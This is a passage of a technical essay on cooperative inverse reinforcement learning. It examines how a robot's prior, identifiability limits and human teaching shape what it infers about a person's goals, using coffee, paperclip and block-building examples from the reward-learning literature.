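Then she moves house. The new kitchen has decaffeinated coffee and black tea, and the robot must have a drink ready before she comes downstairs. It expects the coffee to be worth 0.7 and the tea 0.3, so it makes the coffee. A robot that started at 30/70 makes the tea. The two robots have seen the same thousand mornings and have always acted alike until now, but one of them makes the wrong drink because of its initial estimate.

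A single choice by the human in the new kitchen would be more informative than all the earlier ones. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 2, she is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick a drink worth 1 as a drink worth 0. If she picks the black tea, the probability the robot assigns to taste falls from 70 to 24 per cent. If she picks the decaffeinated coffee, it rises to about 95 per cent.

Amin and Singh use mazes to make the same point. An agent that always takes the shortest route to square x may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on some of the shortest routes. Observing the agent in a different maze can show which is true. In one of their examples, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which also shows roughly how much it values each square.

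The robot can face a new decision even when the human's surroundings stay the same, because it often has options that the human never had. A human who buys whatever the corner shop sells gives little evidence about what she would like from a warehouse with ten thousand products, but a robot that orders online has to choose from that warehouse.

Ambiguity does no harm if the same policy is best under every remaining candidate reward, because that policy is also best under any weighted average of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a more general test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A source of data is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result for that purpose. Data from the old kitchen passes this test for making drinks there but not elsewhere.

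### The scale of each candidate

When the robot can learn nothing more, it acts on the probability-weighted average of the candidate rewards, so an objective's influence depends on both its probability and the size of its rewards. In the new kitchen, suppose a drink with caffeine is worth 2 under the caffeine objective instead of 1. The black tea then has an expected value of 0.6, just below the coffee's 0.7. If caffeine is worth 3, the tea has an expected value of 0.9 and the robot switches to tea, although its beliefs are still 70/30. The prior therefore doesn't settle the robot's decision unless the designer also fixes the scale of each objective's rewards.

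Adding a constant to one candidate objective, or shaping it within a fixed environment, has no such effect, because either change shifts the value of every policy equally.

A human who never makes mistakes takes the coffee whether caffeine is worth 1 or 3 to her, so the robot can't tell which by watching her. Mistakes can reveal the difference if the robot knows β. With β = 2, a human takes the coffee in the old kitchen on 88 per cent of mornings if caffeine is worth 1 to her and on 99.8 per cent if it is worth 3. But β and the size of the reward enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product, so a human with β = 2/3 for whom caffeine is worth 3 also takes the coffee 88 per cent of the time.

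Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate the reward and the noise parameter β together, with a gamma prior on β. Their data can determine the product of reward and β, but the split between them depends on the priors. This matters less if β is the same for every candidate objective, because an error in β then rescales all the candidates equally and doesn't change the robot's choice. It matters more if the robot thinks that people attend more closely to some goals than to others, such as to their medication than to the taste of their drinks.

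Amin and Singh set the scale by convention, giving the worst state a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. This is harmless for describing one agent's reward, as they do. But in a robot that averages over candidate objectives, using the same convention would mean assuming that the gap between the best and worst states matters equally to the human whichever objective she has.

### More environments, other discount rates

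Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much one environment leaves open. Their human gets a small bonus for keeping her choices varied, which leads to behaviour much like the Boltzmann model's. The weight λ on this bonus plays the role of 1/β. If an observer knows her policy π perfectly, then for any function v whatsoever the reward

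f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, where the sum runs over the next states s′. No other rewards do. The function v is the value of being in each state, counting everything that follows. A person who walks to the fridge may enjoy standing at the fridge or may want what comes next, and her policy in one environment fits either story.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. In a kitchen with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only 3 independent numbers per state, or 30 in total. This leaves 10 of the 40 reward numbers free.

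An observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching the human under two different sets of transition probabilities or two different discount factors. Each policy gives a set of linear equations in the unknown values, and since the reward is the same in both cases, the observer can subtract one set from the other. Cao and colleagues prove that this fixes the reward up to an added constant if the two environments differ enough, meaning that a certain linear system has only trivial solutions. The kettle example shows why a second discount factor helps. If the human became more impatient, with γ = 0.5, but kept the shaped reward designed for γ = 0.9, boiling water for no purpose would earn her 3.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 2.4. She would start doing it, whereas under the original reward she would not.

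Two environments that barely differ satisfy the condition in theory but help little in practice. Cao and colleagues note that small errors in the estimated policies can then become large errors in the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 follow-up, studies several experts who share a reward but differ in their dynamics and discount rates.

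A known deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. At the last step before the deadline, the only later reward is a final payoff. If the observer knows that payoff, the human's choices at that step show how the immediate rewards of the actions in each state compare. Her earlier choices then relate the rewards in different states. For a reward that doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant, provided that she can reach every state and that her actions vary enough in where they lead. A reward that depends only on the state can also be identifiable without a second environment if the transitions meet certain conditions.

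An observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an experimenter who can impose any transition probabilities at all:

1. Pair off the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay in a state or move to the other. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. Half the candidates for the best state drop out each round, and a similar search finds the worst.
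2. In each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. The state's value is then 1 − α, on a scale that gives the worst state 0 and the best state 1.

The procedure can apply the same step to many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough. The procedure assumes that the agent never makes mistakes and that the experimenter sees its full policy every time. Amin and Singh acknowledge that this much control over the environment is unrealistic, and also give a greedy method for choosing among a limited set of environments. In their tests on ten-by-ten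 mazes with rewards between 0 and 10, the best of many attempts to learn from a single maze still had an error of more than 5 on at least one square.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes asking for more demonstrations in the same environment from choosing new environments for the expert to act in. More demonstrations mainly help when the expert's policy is poorly known in some states, which is a different problem from several objectives explaining the same behaviour. The paper also compares its approach to a game in which a leader designs the follower's environment by committing to a policy. A CIRL robot can do some of this, because its actions are part of the human's environment. For example, it could put black tea and decaffeinated coffee on the counter in the old kitchen and see which she takes.

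Recent work has extended these results to new settings, but the basic ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the single-environment theorem to very general state and action spaces. The reward there is identifiable only up to shaping and up to changes in situations that the expert encounters with probability zero. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one compatible reward as its target. Cao and colleagues show that many older methods make such a choice implicitly by setting v to a constant, which treats the human as short-sighted. For a CIRL robot, a rule of this kind would act as a prior that observation in the same environment can never correct.

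*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents who respond to one another, which is closer to CIRL. A player's exact reward can be impossible to recover from observing one fixed pair of policies. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, and shows that one fixed pair can be insufficient even for that. Where exact recovery is possible, the paper's error bound depends on how often the players take their rarest actions, and can become exponentially large. A competent human rarely takes an action she would regret, so the robot gets little evidence of how bad such an action would be.

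### What other kinds of evidence leave open

People can rank outcomes or choose between gambles instead of demonstrating. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined about the objective in one fixed environment, even with unlimited data. Some of their results concern trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

| What the robot has observed | What stays open |
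|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann policy, with β known | Shaping, and shifts of reward between the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noiseless comparisons of any two pieces of trajectory | Scale at least, and sometimes more |
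| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Scale, shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the rewards of unreachable events |

A robot can learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. If a person ranks outcome A above C 60 per cent of the time and B above C 95 per cent of the time, the frequencies show how large the differences are, whereas a perfect ranking shows only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on unlimited data and on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form. With other kinds of noise, the frequencies may not show how large the differences are.

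Combining two kinds of evidence helps if each rules out objectives that the other allows. But within a single environment, most kinds of evidence allow similar sets of objectives, so Skalse and colleagues expect more from data gathered in several environments.

The shifts of reward in the table's second row can do great damage when the environment changes. Suppose a toaster burns half of all slices. One objective gives 2 for golden toast and 0 for burnt, and another reverses these values. Both make using the toaster worth 1 on average, so they predict the same behaviour until somebody buys a toaster that never burns anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever two environments differ in their transition probabilities, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have any average value in the new one. The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it does not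 apply directly to the CIRL game as defined earlier, although the dead switch shows that shaping can cause similar trouble there.

### Goals or mistakes?

Everything so far assumes that the robot knows how the human turns an objective into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

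Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. This is because a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy fits any reward function. Watching the person in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity, since a planner can be wrong in all of them. The probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, weighted by the prior probability of each, so it is undefined until somebody supplies those weights. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the robot does, some reward function would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

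The usual remedy for theorems of this kind is Occam's razor, which here means a prior that favours pairs with a short description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of a description by the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They then look at three absurd explanations of the human's policy:

- she values nothing, and simply follows this policy;
- she values doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
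- she hates doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can turn the policy into any of these pairs. Any pair that explains the policy, including the simplest, yields the policy in one short step, by applying its planner p to its reward R. The absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. A fourth pair reverses the true explanation by replacing R with −R and the planner with one that flips the sign of any reward before planning. It produces the same behaviour and its program is about as short, but it implies that the human wants the opposite of what she really wants and completely fails to get it.

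The argument depends on the programming language. A language could be designed in which a single character stands for the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, such as changing a sign, have short programs. They conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they argue that a realistic planner has to include many details, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person.

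The sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is the most troubling case for a robot that averages over its candidates. Suppose the prior halves a candidate's probability for each extra bit of program length. If the two versions have the same length, R and −R cancel and the robot has no reason to do anything. If the reversed version is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight, and the robot works against the human. The ratio stays at 2 to 1 forever, by the same two-line proof as before.

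CIRL avoids the problem by assuming a human model that specifies which planner to use, though a false assumption about the human's rationality creates other dangers. It remains unclear how much a designer has to assume. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a minimal set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. They mention one promising attempt, in which a planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent.

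Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis make the fairly weak assumption that an agent is Boltzmann-rational with unknown reliability. In experiments where they knew the agents' true preferences, this assumption was enough to compute policies that served those preferences significantly better than the agents' own policies did.

The way a person decides may also provide information about their objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and the call alone doesn't show which. If she calls because of her cards, she wants the money. If she ignores her cards and calls because Bob's confidence has convinced her that he will win, she wants to flatter him. Using this with real people would require knowing what the processes in their brains represent, which is itself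 a hard problem.

The designer can deal with the sign reversal by assuming only that the human probably does better than chance at getting what she wants. Suppose the designer therefore gives R a probability of 90 per cent and −R a probability of 10 per cent. No observation will ever change those probabilities, but the average of the two objectives is 0.9R − 0.1R = 0.8R, and the best policy for 0.8R is also the best policy for R. Any prior that gives R more than half the weight leads to the same policy. The explanation that the human values doing exactly what she does is harder to exclude, because it makes her perfectly competent. Ruling it out requires a further assumption about what people value, for instance that they care about how the world turns out and not about performing those particular actions.

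## Does a human who teaches make the prior matter less?

So far the human has mostly acted as if nobody were watching her, but the rules of a CIRL game give her a reason to teach the robot. Teaching changes how likely she is to take each action under each objective, and therefore how much evidence a single action can provide against a bad prior.

### Paperclips and staples, with a teacher

In the original office-supplies game, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. After the human has made two items, the robot makes 90 staples if its posterior mean for θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if the mean is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

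A human who demonstrates as an expert maximizes her own immediate reward and ignores the robot. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) to her, two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. She therefore makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if it equals 0.5. If she makes two staples, the robot learns only that θ is below 0.5, so its next move depends on how its prior distributes probability within that range.

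Suppose the robot thinks that the only possible values of θ below 0.5 are 0.2 and 0.49. A human with either value makes two staples, so the robot can't tell from the staples which value she has. If it initially found the two values equally likely, its mean estimate of θ after seeing the staples is 0.345, and it makes 90 staples. If it initially gave 0.49 nine times the weight of 0.2, its mean estimate is 0.461, and it makes 50 of each. If the human's θ is 0.2, the 90 staples are worth 72 to her and the mixture 50. If her θ is 0.49, the staples are worth 45.9 and the mixture 50.

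Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out what a human does if she takes the robot's reaction into account. If she makes two staples and the robot follows with 90 more, the total is worth 92(1 − θ) to her. If she makes one of each and the robot follows with 50 of each, the total is worth 51 whatever θ is. These are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446, and the same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, about 0.554. Between those values she makes one of each. At θ = 0.49, this gives her 0.02 less than making two staples would on her own turn, but 4.1 more on the robot's.

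The following arithmetic, which goes beyond the paper, shows how her teaching affects the prior's influence. If a robot that knows her strategy sees her make one of each, its posterior lies entirely between 41/92 and 51/92. That range is inside the range from 4/9 to 5/9, so the robot makes the mixture whatever its prior was. If it sees her make two staples, it knows that θ is below 41/92, or 0.4457, and it makes staples if its posterior mean is below 4/9, or 0.4444. The only exceptions are priors that leave the mean between those two numbers, an interval 1/828 wide. Only an extremely concentrated prior does that. If as little as 0.3 per cent of the prior's weight below 41/92 is at θ = 0, the mean is below 4/9 and the robot makes staples. There is a second interval of the same width on the paperclip side.

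Both robots from the example now do the right thing for both humans, because the human with θ = 0.49 makes one of each and the human with θ = 0.2 makes two staples. But the robot has to know that the human is teaching. A literal robot, which interprets her actions as if she were acting alone, would still infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. If it gave 0.49 nine times as much weight as 0.2, it would still make the mixture for a human who wants staples.

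### The 2016 theorem and experiment

The example proves Theorem 3 of the 2016 paper: in some two-phase games, if the robot plays its best response to an expert demonstrator, the human's best response is not to demonstrate as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption of expert demonstration in most IRL methods, because demonstrating differently can be the users' best response.

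They also tested the idea in a simulation where a human steered a robot around a grid in which some areas were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act alone from a random starting point. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest around one point on the map. In one condition, the human demonstrated as an expert. In the other, she chose a path that balanced earning reward herself against matching the feature totals the robot would expect from someone with her true θ. They tested each policy on the same 500 randomly drawn reward parameters.

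In the paper's illustration, the expert walks straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. The teacher visits both valuable areas. Across the experiment, teaching did better on all three measures (p < 0.0001 for each):

- regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one;
- the KL divergence between the paths that the inferred and true rewards predict;
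- the straight-line distance between the inferred and true reward vectors.

On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which the paper attributes to 3 features being easier to teach. In a follow-up, regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of human competence. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the teacher. If it expects perfection, many rewards predict the same best path, so the teacher cannot show which one is correct.

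The robot in this experiment was literal, and its prior was the same in every condition. The results therefore show that a demonstration meant to teach is more informative, but not how far it can shift the beliefs of a robot whose prior is badly wrong.

### Reading an action as a lesson

A robot can learn more from the same behaviour if it expects to be taught. Researchers call such a robot pragmatic, by analogy with a listener who works out what a speaker means by considering what she could have said instead. They call a human pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot. Her choice of action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on what the robot expects her to do.

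Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, deal with the circle by looking for a fixed point. They let the human see the robot's move aᴿ before she chooses her own action a, and they give her a noisy choice rule:

π(a | s, b, aᴿ, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, a, aᴿ; θ))

This resembles the ordinary Boltzmann model, except that Q now depends on the robot's belief b and accounts for everything the robot will do after learning from a. The robot uses the same π as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Q therefore depends on the robot's next belief, that belief depends on π, and π depends on Q. The method starts at the end of the game, when there is nothing left to teach, and works backwards, finding a π and an updating rule that are consistent with each other at each step.

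In their kitchen example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need tomatoes and toasted bread, but only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn the human waits. A literal robot learns too little from this to correct its initial belief, and it fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot that sees the same actions reasons that someone who wanted salad, and knew she was being watched, would have added the spinach, so it corrects its belief and switches to soup.

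In simulations with four recipes and a uniform prior, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right dish 97 per cent of the time at β = 5. A literal robot paired with a human who ignored its inferences did so 46 per cent of the time. The difference nearly disappeared when the human was very noisy (29 against 24 per cent at β = 1), because it is hard to learn from a human who makes many mistakes.

Malik and colleagues found more deliberate signals in their own kitchen example, where the human wants a sandwich or tomato soup. A human acting alone picks at random among the ingredients that suit her dish, which are bread, meat and tomatoes for soup, and bread and meat for a sandwich. She is therefore only 1.5 times as likely to choose bread if she wants a sandwich as if she wants soup. In the optimal CIRL solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich.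 This tells the robot exactly which dish she wants, although doing nothing would be pointless if she were alone.

### One action against a bad prior

Lazarski and Fisac examine directly how far a single lesson can move a robot with an unfavourable prior. In their task a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of four blocks, and two blocks already stand one on top of the other. To complete the wide shape, both remaining blocks must go at the side. To complete the tall shape, one must go at the side and one on top. The human places a block and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns a point and each incorrect block loses one. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, to which the robot gives a prior probability b. The analysis builds up four players in turn, here with b = 0.2:

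1. The first is a human who acts as if alone. If she wants the wide shape, she always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, either position is equally good, so she chooses at random.
2. The second is a literal robot that expects this human. It sees a block at the side, which is certain under one goal and has a probability of one half under the other, so its belief in the wide shape rises to 2b/(1 + b). That is 1/3 when b = 0.2, and the robot should still build the tall shape.
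3. The third is a human who teaches that literal robot, which she expects to make some mistakes (β = 1 for the robot). If she wants the tall shape, a block on top now has an expected score of 1.76 and a block at the side only 1.32, because the block on top leaves the robot in less doubt. If she wants the wide shape, the side is still better, at 0.68 against −0.24.
4. The fourth is a pragmatic robot that expects the teacher. Anyone who wanted the tall shape would have placed her block on top, so a block at the side means that she wants the wide shape.

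Lazarski and Fisac call the expression in the second step an inference ceiling. Treating the human as more competent raises the literal robot's belief towards 2b/(1 + b) but never beyond it. If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half and the robot places its last block on top. A human who wants the wide shape cannot prevent this. If she places her own block on top instead, the robot becomes sure that she wants the tall shape and completes it.

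More generally, if an action is one of k equally good choices under the true goal and one of m under the rival goal, a literal robot that sees the action multiplies the odds in favor of the true goal by at most m/k.

The pragmatic robot has no such ceiling. By Proposition 1 of the paper, if an action is optimal only for a teacher with one particular goal, the robot's belief in that goal tends to 1 as the human approaches perfect rationality. In the block task, this happens from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

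The literal robot has difficulty partly because the task leaves time for only one signal. The human could give it several independent signals of the same strength by, for instance, starting a new building each day with the same shape in mind. By the log-odds rule, each block at the side doubles the odds of the intended shape. From a prior of 1 per cent, seven such signals bring the odds to 128 to 99, and the robot switches to the intended shape after completing the wrong one six times. From a prior of one in a million, it needs 20 signals.

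### The conditions for one-step certainty

Lazarski and Fisac require three conditions for a lesson to reveal the human's goal at once and without loss. First, the best teaching actions for different goals must not overlap, so that each action identifies one goal. Second, after a teaching action, the team must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call a game with both properties action-separable. Third, both players must be perfectly rational, in the limit where β goes to infinity. Their Theorem 1 then guarantees that the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human form an optimal pair for the rest of the game, without further rounds of reasoning about each other. A short algorithm checks whether a game qualifies, and its running time grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions each player has.

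Many games don't qualify. A human with two possible moves cannot identify one of three shapes in a single move. In the office-supplies game, the human has three actions but θ can take infinitely many values, and at θ = 0.49 she must give up 0.02 of her own reward to teach. The paper leaves to future work the case where one action suits several goals and a lesson only narrows them down.

Perfect rationality is the most demanding condition, and it makes the prior matter again. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is 1 per cent, a literal robot will very probably build the tall shape whatever the human does, so a human who wants the tall shape hardly needs to teach. By the paper's formulas, again with β = 1 for the imagined literal robot, placing her block on top earns her only 0.017 points more than placing it at the side. The pragmatic robot can take a block at the side as a sign of the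 wide shape only if it assumes that she would almost never overlook so small a difference.

The human's β would have to be about 270 for the robot's belief to pass one half. Other noise levels for the imagined robot lower that figure only to about 250. With a prior of 20 per cent, a β of about 3 is enough. At β = 5 and a prior of 1 per cent, the pragmatic robot's belief ends up at about 2 per cent, no better than the literal robot's ceiling. Lazarski and Fisac show that, in general, for priors below 1/3, the human's rationality has to grow exponentially with the rationality of the literal robot she imagines. They correctly emphasize that a perfectly rational human would exploit even a vanishing advantage, but real people would not.

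Starting from a literal robot also limits which signals can emerge from this kind of reasoning. The human in the old kitchen always drinks coffee, either for its taste or for the caffeine. She could in principle tell the robot that she wants caffeine by choosing the herbal tea one morning, if the two had agreed on that meaning beforehand. That one wasted cup could spare her years of decaffeinated coffee. But a literal robot would treat the herbal tea as a slip, equally likely under both objectives, and its belief would not change. A human reasoning about that robot has no reason to choose the tea, so the signal never acquires a meaning.

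### What the two players must already share

A teacher has to know what the robot still has to learn, so these results depend on both players knowing the prior. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that a real person can't observe the robot's belief. They assume that she estimates it from the robot's behaviour, and treat her errors as part of the noise in her choices.

A wrong estimate of what the robot knows can do more harm than noise, however. In the soup-and-salad kitchen, suppose the human wants salad and wrongly thinks the robot already knows this. She might leave the spinach to the robot and wait. The robot, which assumes she knows how unsure it is, would take her waiting as a sign that she wants soup. The more the robot treats her actions as teaching, the more this unintended signal misleads it.

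*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) studies teachers and learners who start from different priors. It measures their success by the learner's expected long-run belief in the true hypothesis, and simulates how that belief changes when the priors are perturbed. The block task with a perfectly rational human is unusual because the best teaching action is the same for every prior between 0 and 1, so she can teach well without knowing the robot's prior. With a noisier human, a mismatch can matter, because how strongly the robot updates on her action depends on what it thinks she knows about its belief.

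The players must also agree on what signals mean. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human has a blue button and a red button. Pressing blue for the blue object is a good convention, but pressing blue for the red object works equally well if both players expect it. If they expect different conventions, the robot learns the opposite of what the human intended. People often settle on the most obvious convention, known as a focal point. Lazarski and Fisac use how a human would act alone as the common starting point, so that the convention builds on what people would do anyway. In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a human to follow a coordinated plan, though they think computing such plans may help train people as teachers.

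### If the human isn't teaching

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose which mistake to risk. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two. Let H₀ be a literal human, R₀ the robot that responds best to her, H₁ a pedagogic human who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ the pragmatic robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

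U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The inequalities hold because, in order, R₁ is the best response to H₁, H₁ improves on H₀ when playing with R₀, and R₀ is the best response to H₀. So on any task, a literal robot with a human who teaches does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a human who doesn't.

They then checked this against real behaviour, using data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people online. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal, over tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group played only for points. The other was told that a learner would watch and then play a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own. Both kinds of robot started from a uniform prior and guessed the reward function from what a participant did.

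As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were only playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers, so the problem was how real teachers differed from the model.

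One difference is that not everyone asked to teach did so. The pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed population, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead, so people must also depart from the model in other ways, to which the pragmatic robot is more sensitive. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help.

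The paper explains this with a small example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the objective behind it. Two objectives can each lead to three kinds of behaviour, and there are nine observations to explain. The more accurate model gives the nine true objectives a joint probability of 1/8, lower than the 4/27 from the less accurate one. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second figure, apparently by mistake.) But the less accurate model does better here because its error happens to compensate for a bad prior. The example treats the two objectives as equally likely, although one of them accounts for six of the nine observations. With a prior of two thirds on that objective and one third on the other, the more accurate model gives 4/27 (about 0.148) and the less accurate one gives about 0.128.

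Malik and colleagues ran simulations that varied what the human does separately from what the robot expects the human to do. The table gives the percentage of games in which the pair made the correct dish out of four, with the robot starting from a uniform prior. An "expert" is a human who acts as if alone, and the noisy humans follow a Boltzmann model.

| The human is in fact | Robot expects a rational teacher | a noisy teacher | a rational expert | a noisy expert |
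|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rational teacher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| A noisy teacher | 96 | 97 | 97 | 75 |
| A rational expert | 74 | 69 | 70 | 67 |
| A noisy expert | 36 | 41 | 38 | 48 |

Whether the human teaches matters far more than whether the robot expects her to. A robot that expected a rational expert did as well with teachers as the pragmatic robots did. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that it may be better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that assume they are being taught.

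People seem willing to teach, at least in simple tasks. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 participants cooked with two robots, one that expected teaching and one that didn't, and knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching had a clearly higher success rate only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. But ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, and each game lasted only two moves.

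Lazarski and Fisac reply to the doubts about pragmatic robots by arguing that, even if the model of the human is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot gives her more influence over the outcome because it responds more to what she does, whereas literal robots tend to be overconfident. Their block task lets us check this for a human who isn't teaching. The table below shows how often each robot builds what the human wants, based on the task's payoffs, for perfectly rational players and a robot whose prior for the wide shape is below 1/3.

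| The human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, wants the wide shape | Never | Always |
| Teaches, wants the tall shape | Always | Always |
| Doesn't teach, wants the wide shape | Never | Always |
| Doesn't teach, wants the tall shape | Always | Half the time |

The pragmatic robot fails in the last row because a human who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching places her block at the side half the time, and the robot interprets this as a signal that she wants the wide shape. Suppose nobody teaches and the robot's prior for the wide shape is 10 per cent. If 10 per cent of people actually want the wide shape, the literal robot satisfies 90 per cent of all people and the pragmatic robot 55 per cent. If half of people want it, the literal robot satisfies 50 per cent and the pragmatic robot 75 per cent.

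This is consistent with Milli and Dragan's ranking, which assumes that each robot responds best to the human it expects. That requires the right prior as well as the right human model. When the prior is accurate, the literal robot is the safer choice if people may not be teaching. But if the prior is inaccurate enough, the pragmatic robot can do better even with people who aren't trying to teach it, because in the block task it acts on the human's last move and ignores its prior.

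## Can the robot stop learning before its prior is corrected?

The convergence theorems assume that informative observations keep arriving, but not that anyone has a reason to provide them. In a CIRL game, the robot's own actions help determine what it sees, and a robot that is already fairly sure of the objective may choose actions that teach it nothing. Its prior then persists because the robot never takes the actions that would produce the evidence needed to correct it.

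### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a robot expects to do better if it sees an observation before acting. The robot judges this by its current belief b:

VoI = Σ P(o) · maxₐ V(a, bₒ) − maxₐ V(a, b)

Here the sum runs over the possible observations o, bₒ is the belief the robot would have after seeing o, and V(a, b) is the expected value of action a under belief b. The result is never negative, because the robot can always ignore what it sees. It is zero if every possible observation would lead to the same action.

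Suppose that each round the robot serves coffee or tea, and earns 1 if it serves the drink the human wants and 0 if not. Before serving, it can ask her. This costs 0.1, and her answer settles the matter for good. Nothing else is informative. If the robot gives coffee a probability p of more than one half and never asks, it expects p/(1 − γ) in total. If it asks straight away, it expects 1/(1 − γ) − 0.1. It should therefore ask only if

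(1 − p)/(1 − γ) > 0.1

A robot that is 95 per cent sure the human wants coffee asks only if its discount factor exceeds 0.5. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, the discount factor must exceed 0.99. Delaying the question doesn't help, since the robot's belief will be the same tomorrow.

| Discount factor γ | Confidence above which the robot never asks | Total loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 2 |
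| 0.9 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.9% | 100 |
| 0.999 | 99.99% | 1,000 |

Suppose two robots have γ = 0.9, and one is 99.5 per cent sure that the human wants coffee while the other is 99.5 per cent sure that she wants tea. Each expects an answer to be worth 0.05, which is less than the penalty for asking, so neither asks. If the human wants tea, the first robot serves her coffee forever, while the second serves her tea. Both act optimally given their beliefs. The true objective has positive probability under both priors, and one question would reveal it.

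Most real answers are less conclusive, and a robot that values them one at a time can stop even earlier. Suppose each answer is right only three times in four, and so changes the odds by a factor of 3. A robot that is 95 per cent sure of coffee has odds of 19 to 1, and one answer of "tea" still leaves them above 6 to 1. It would serve coffee either way, so a single question is worth nothing. But three answers of "tea" would make it serve tea instead. With γ = 0.99, that possibility makes a set of three questions worth 0.625, about twice the 0.3 penalty for asking them.

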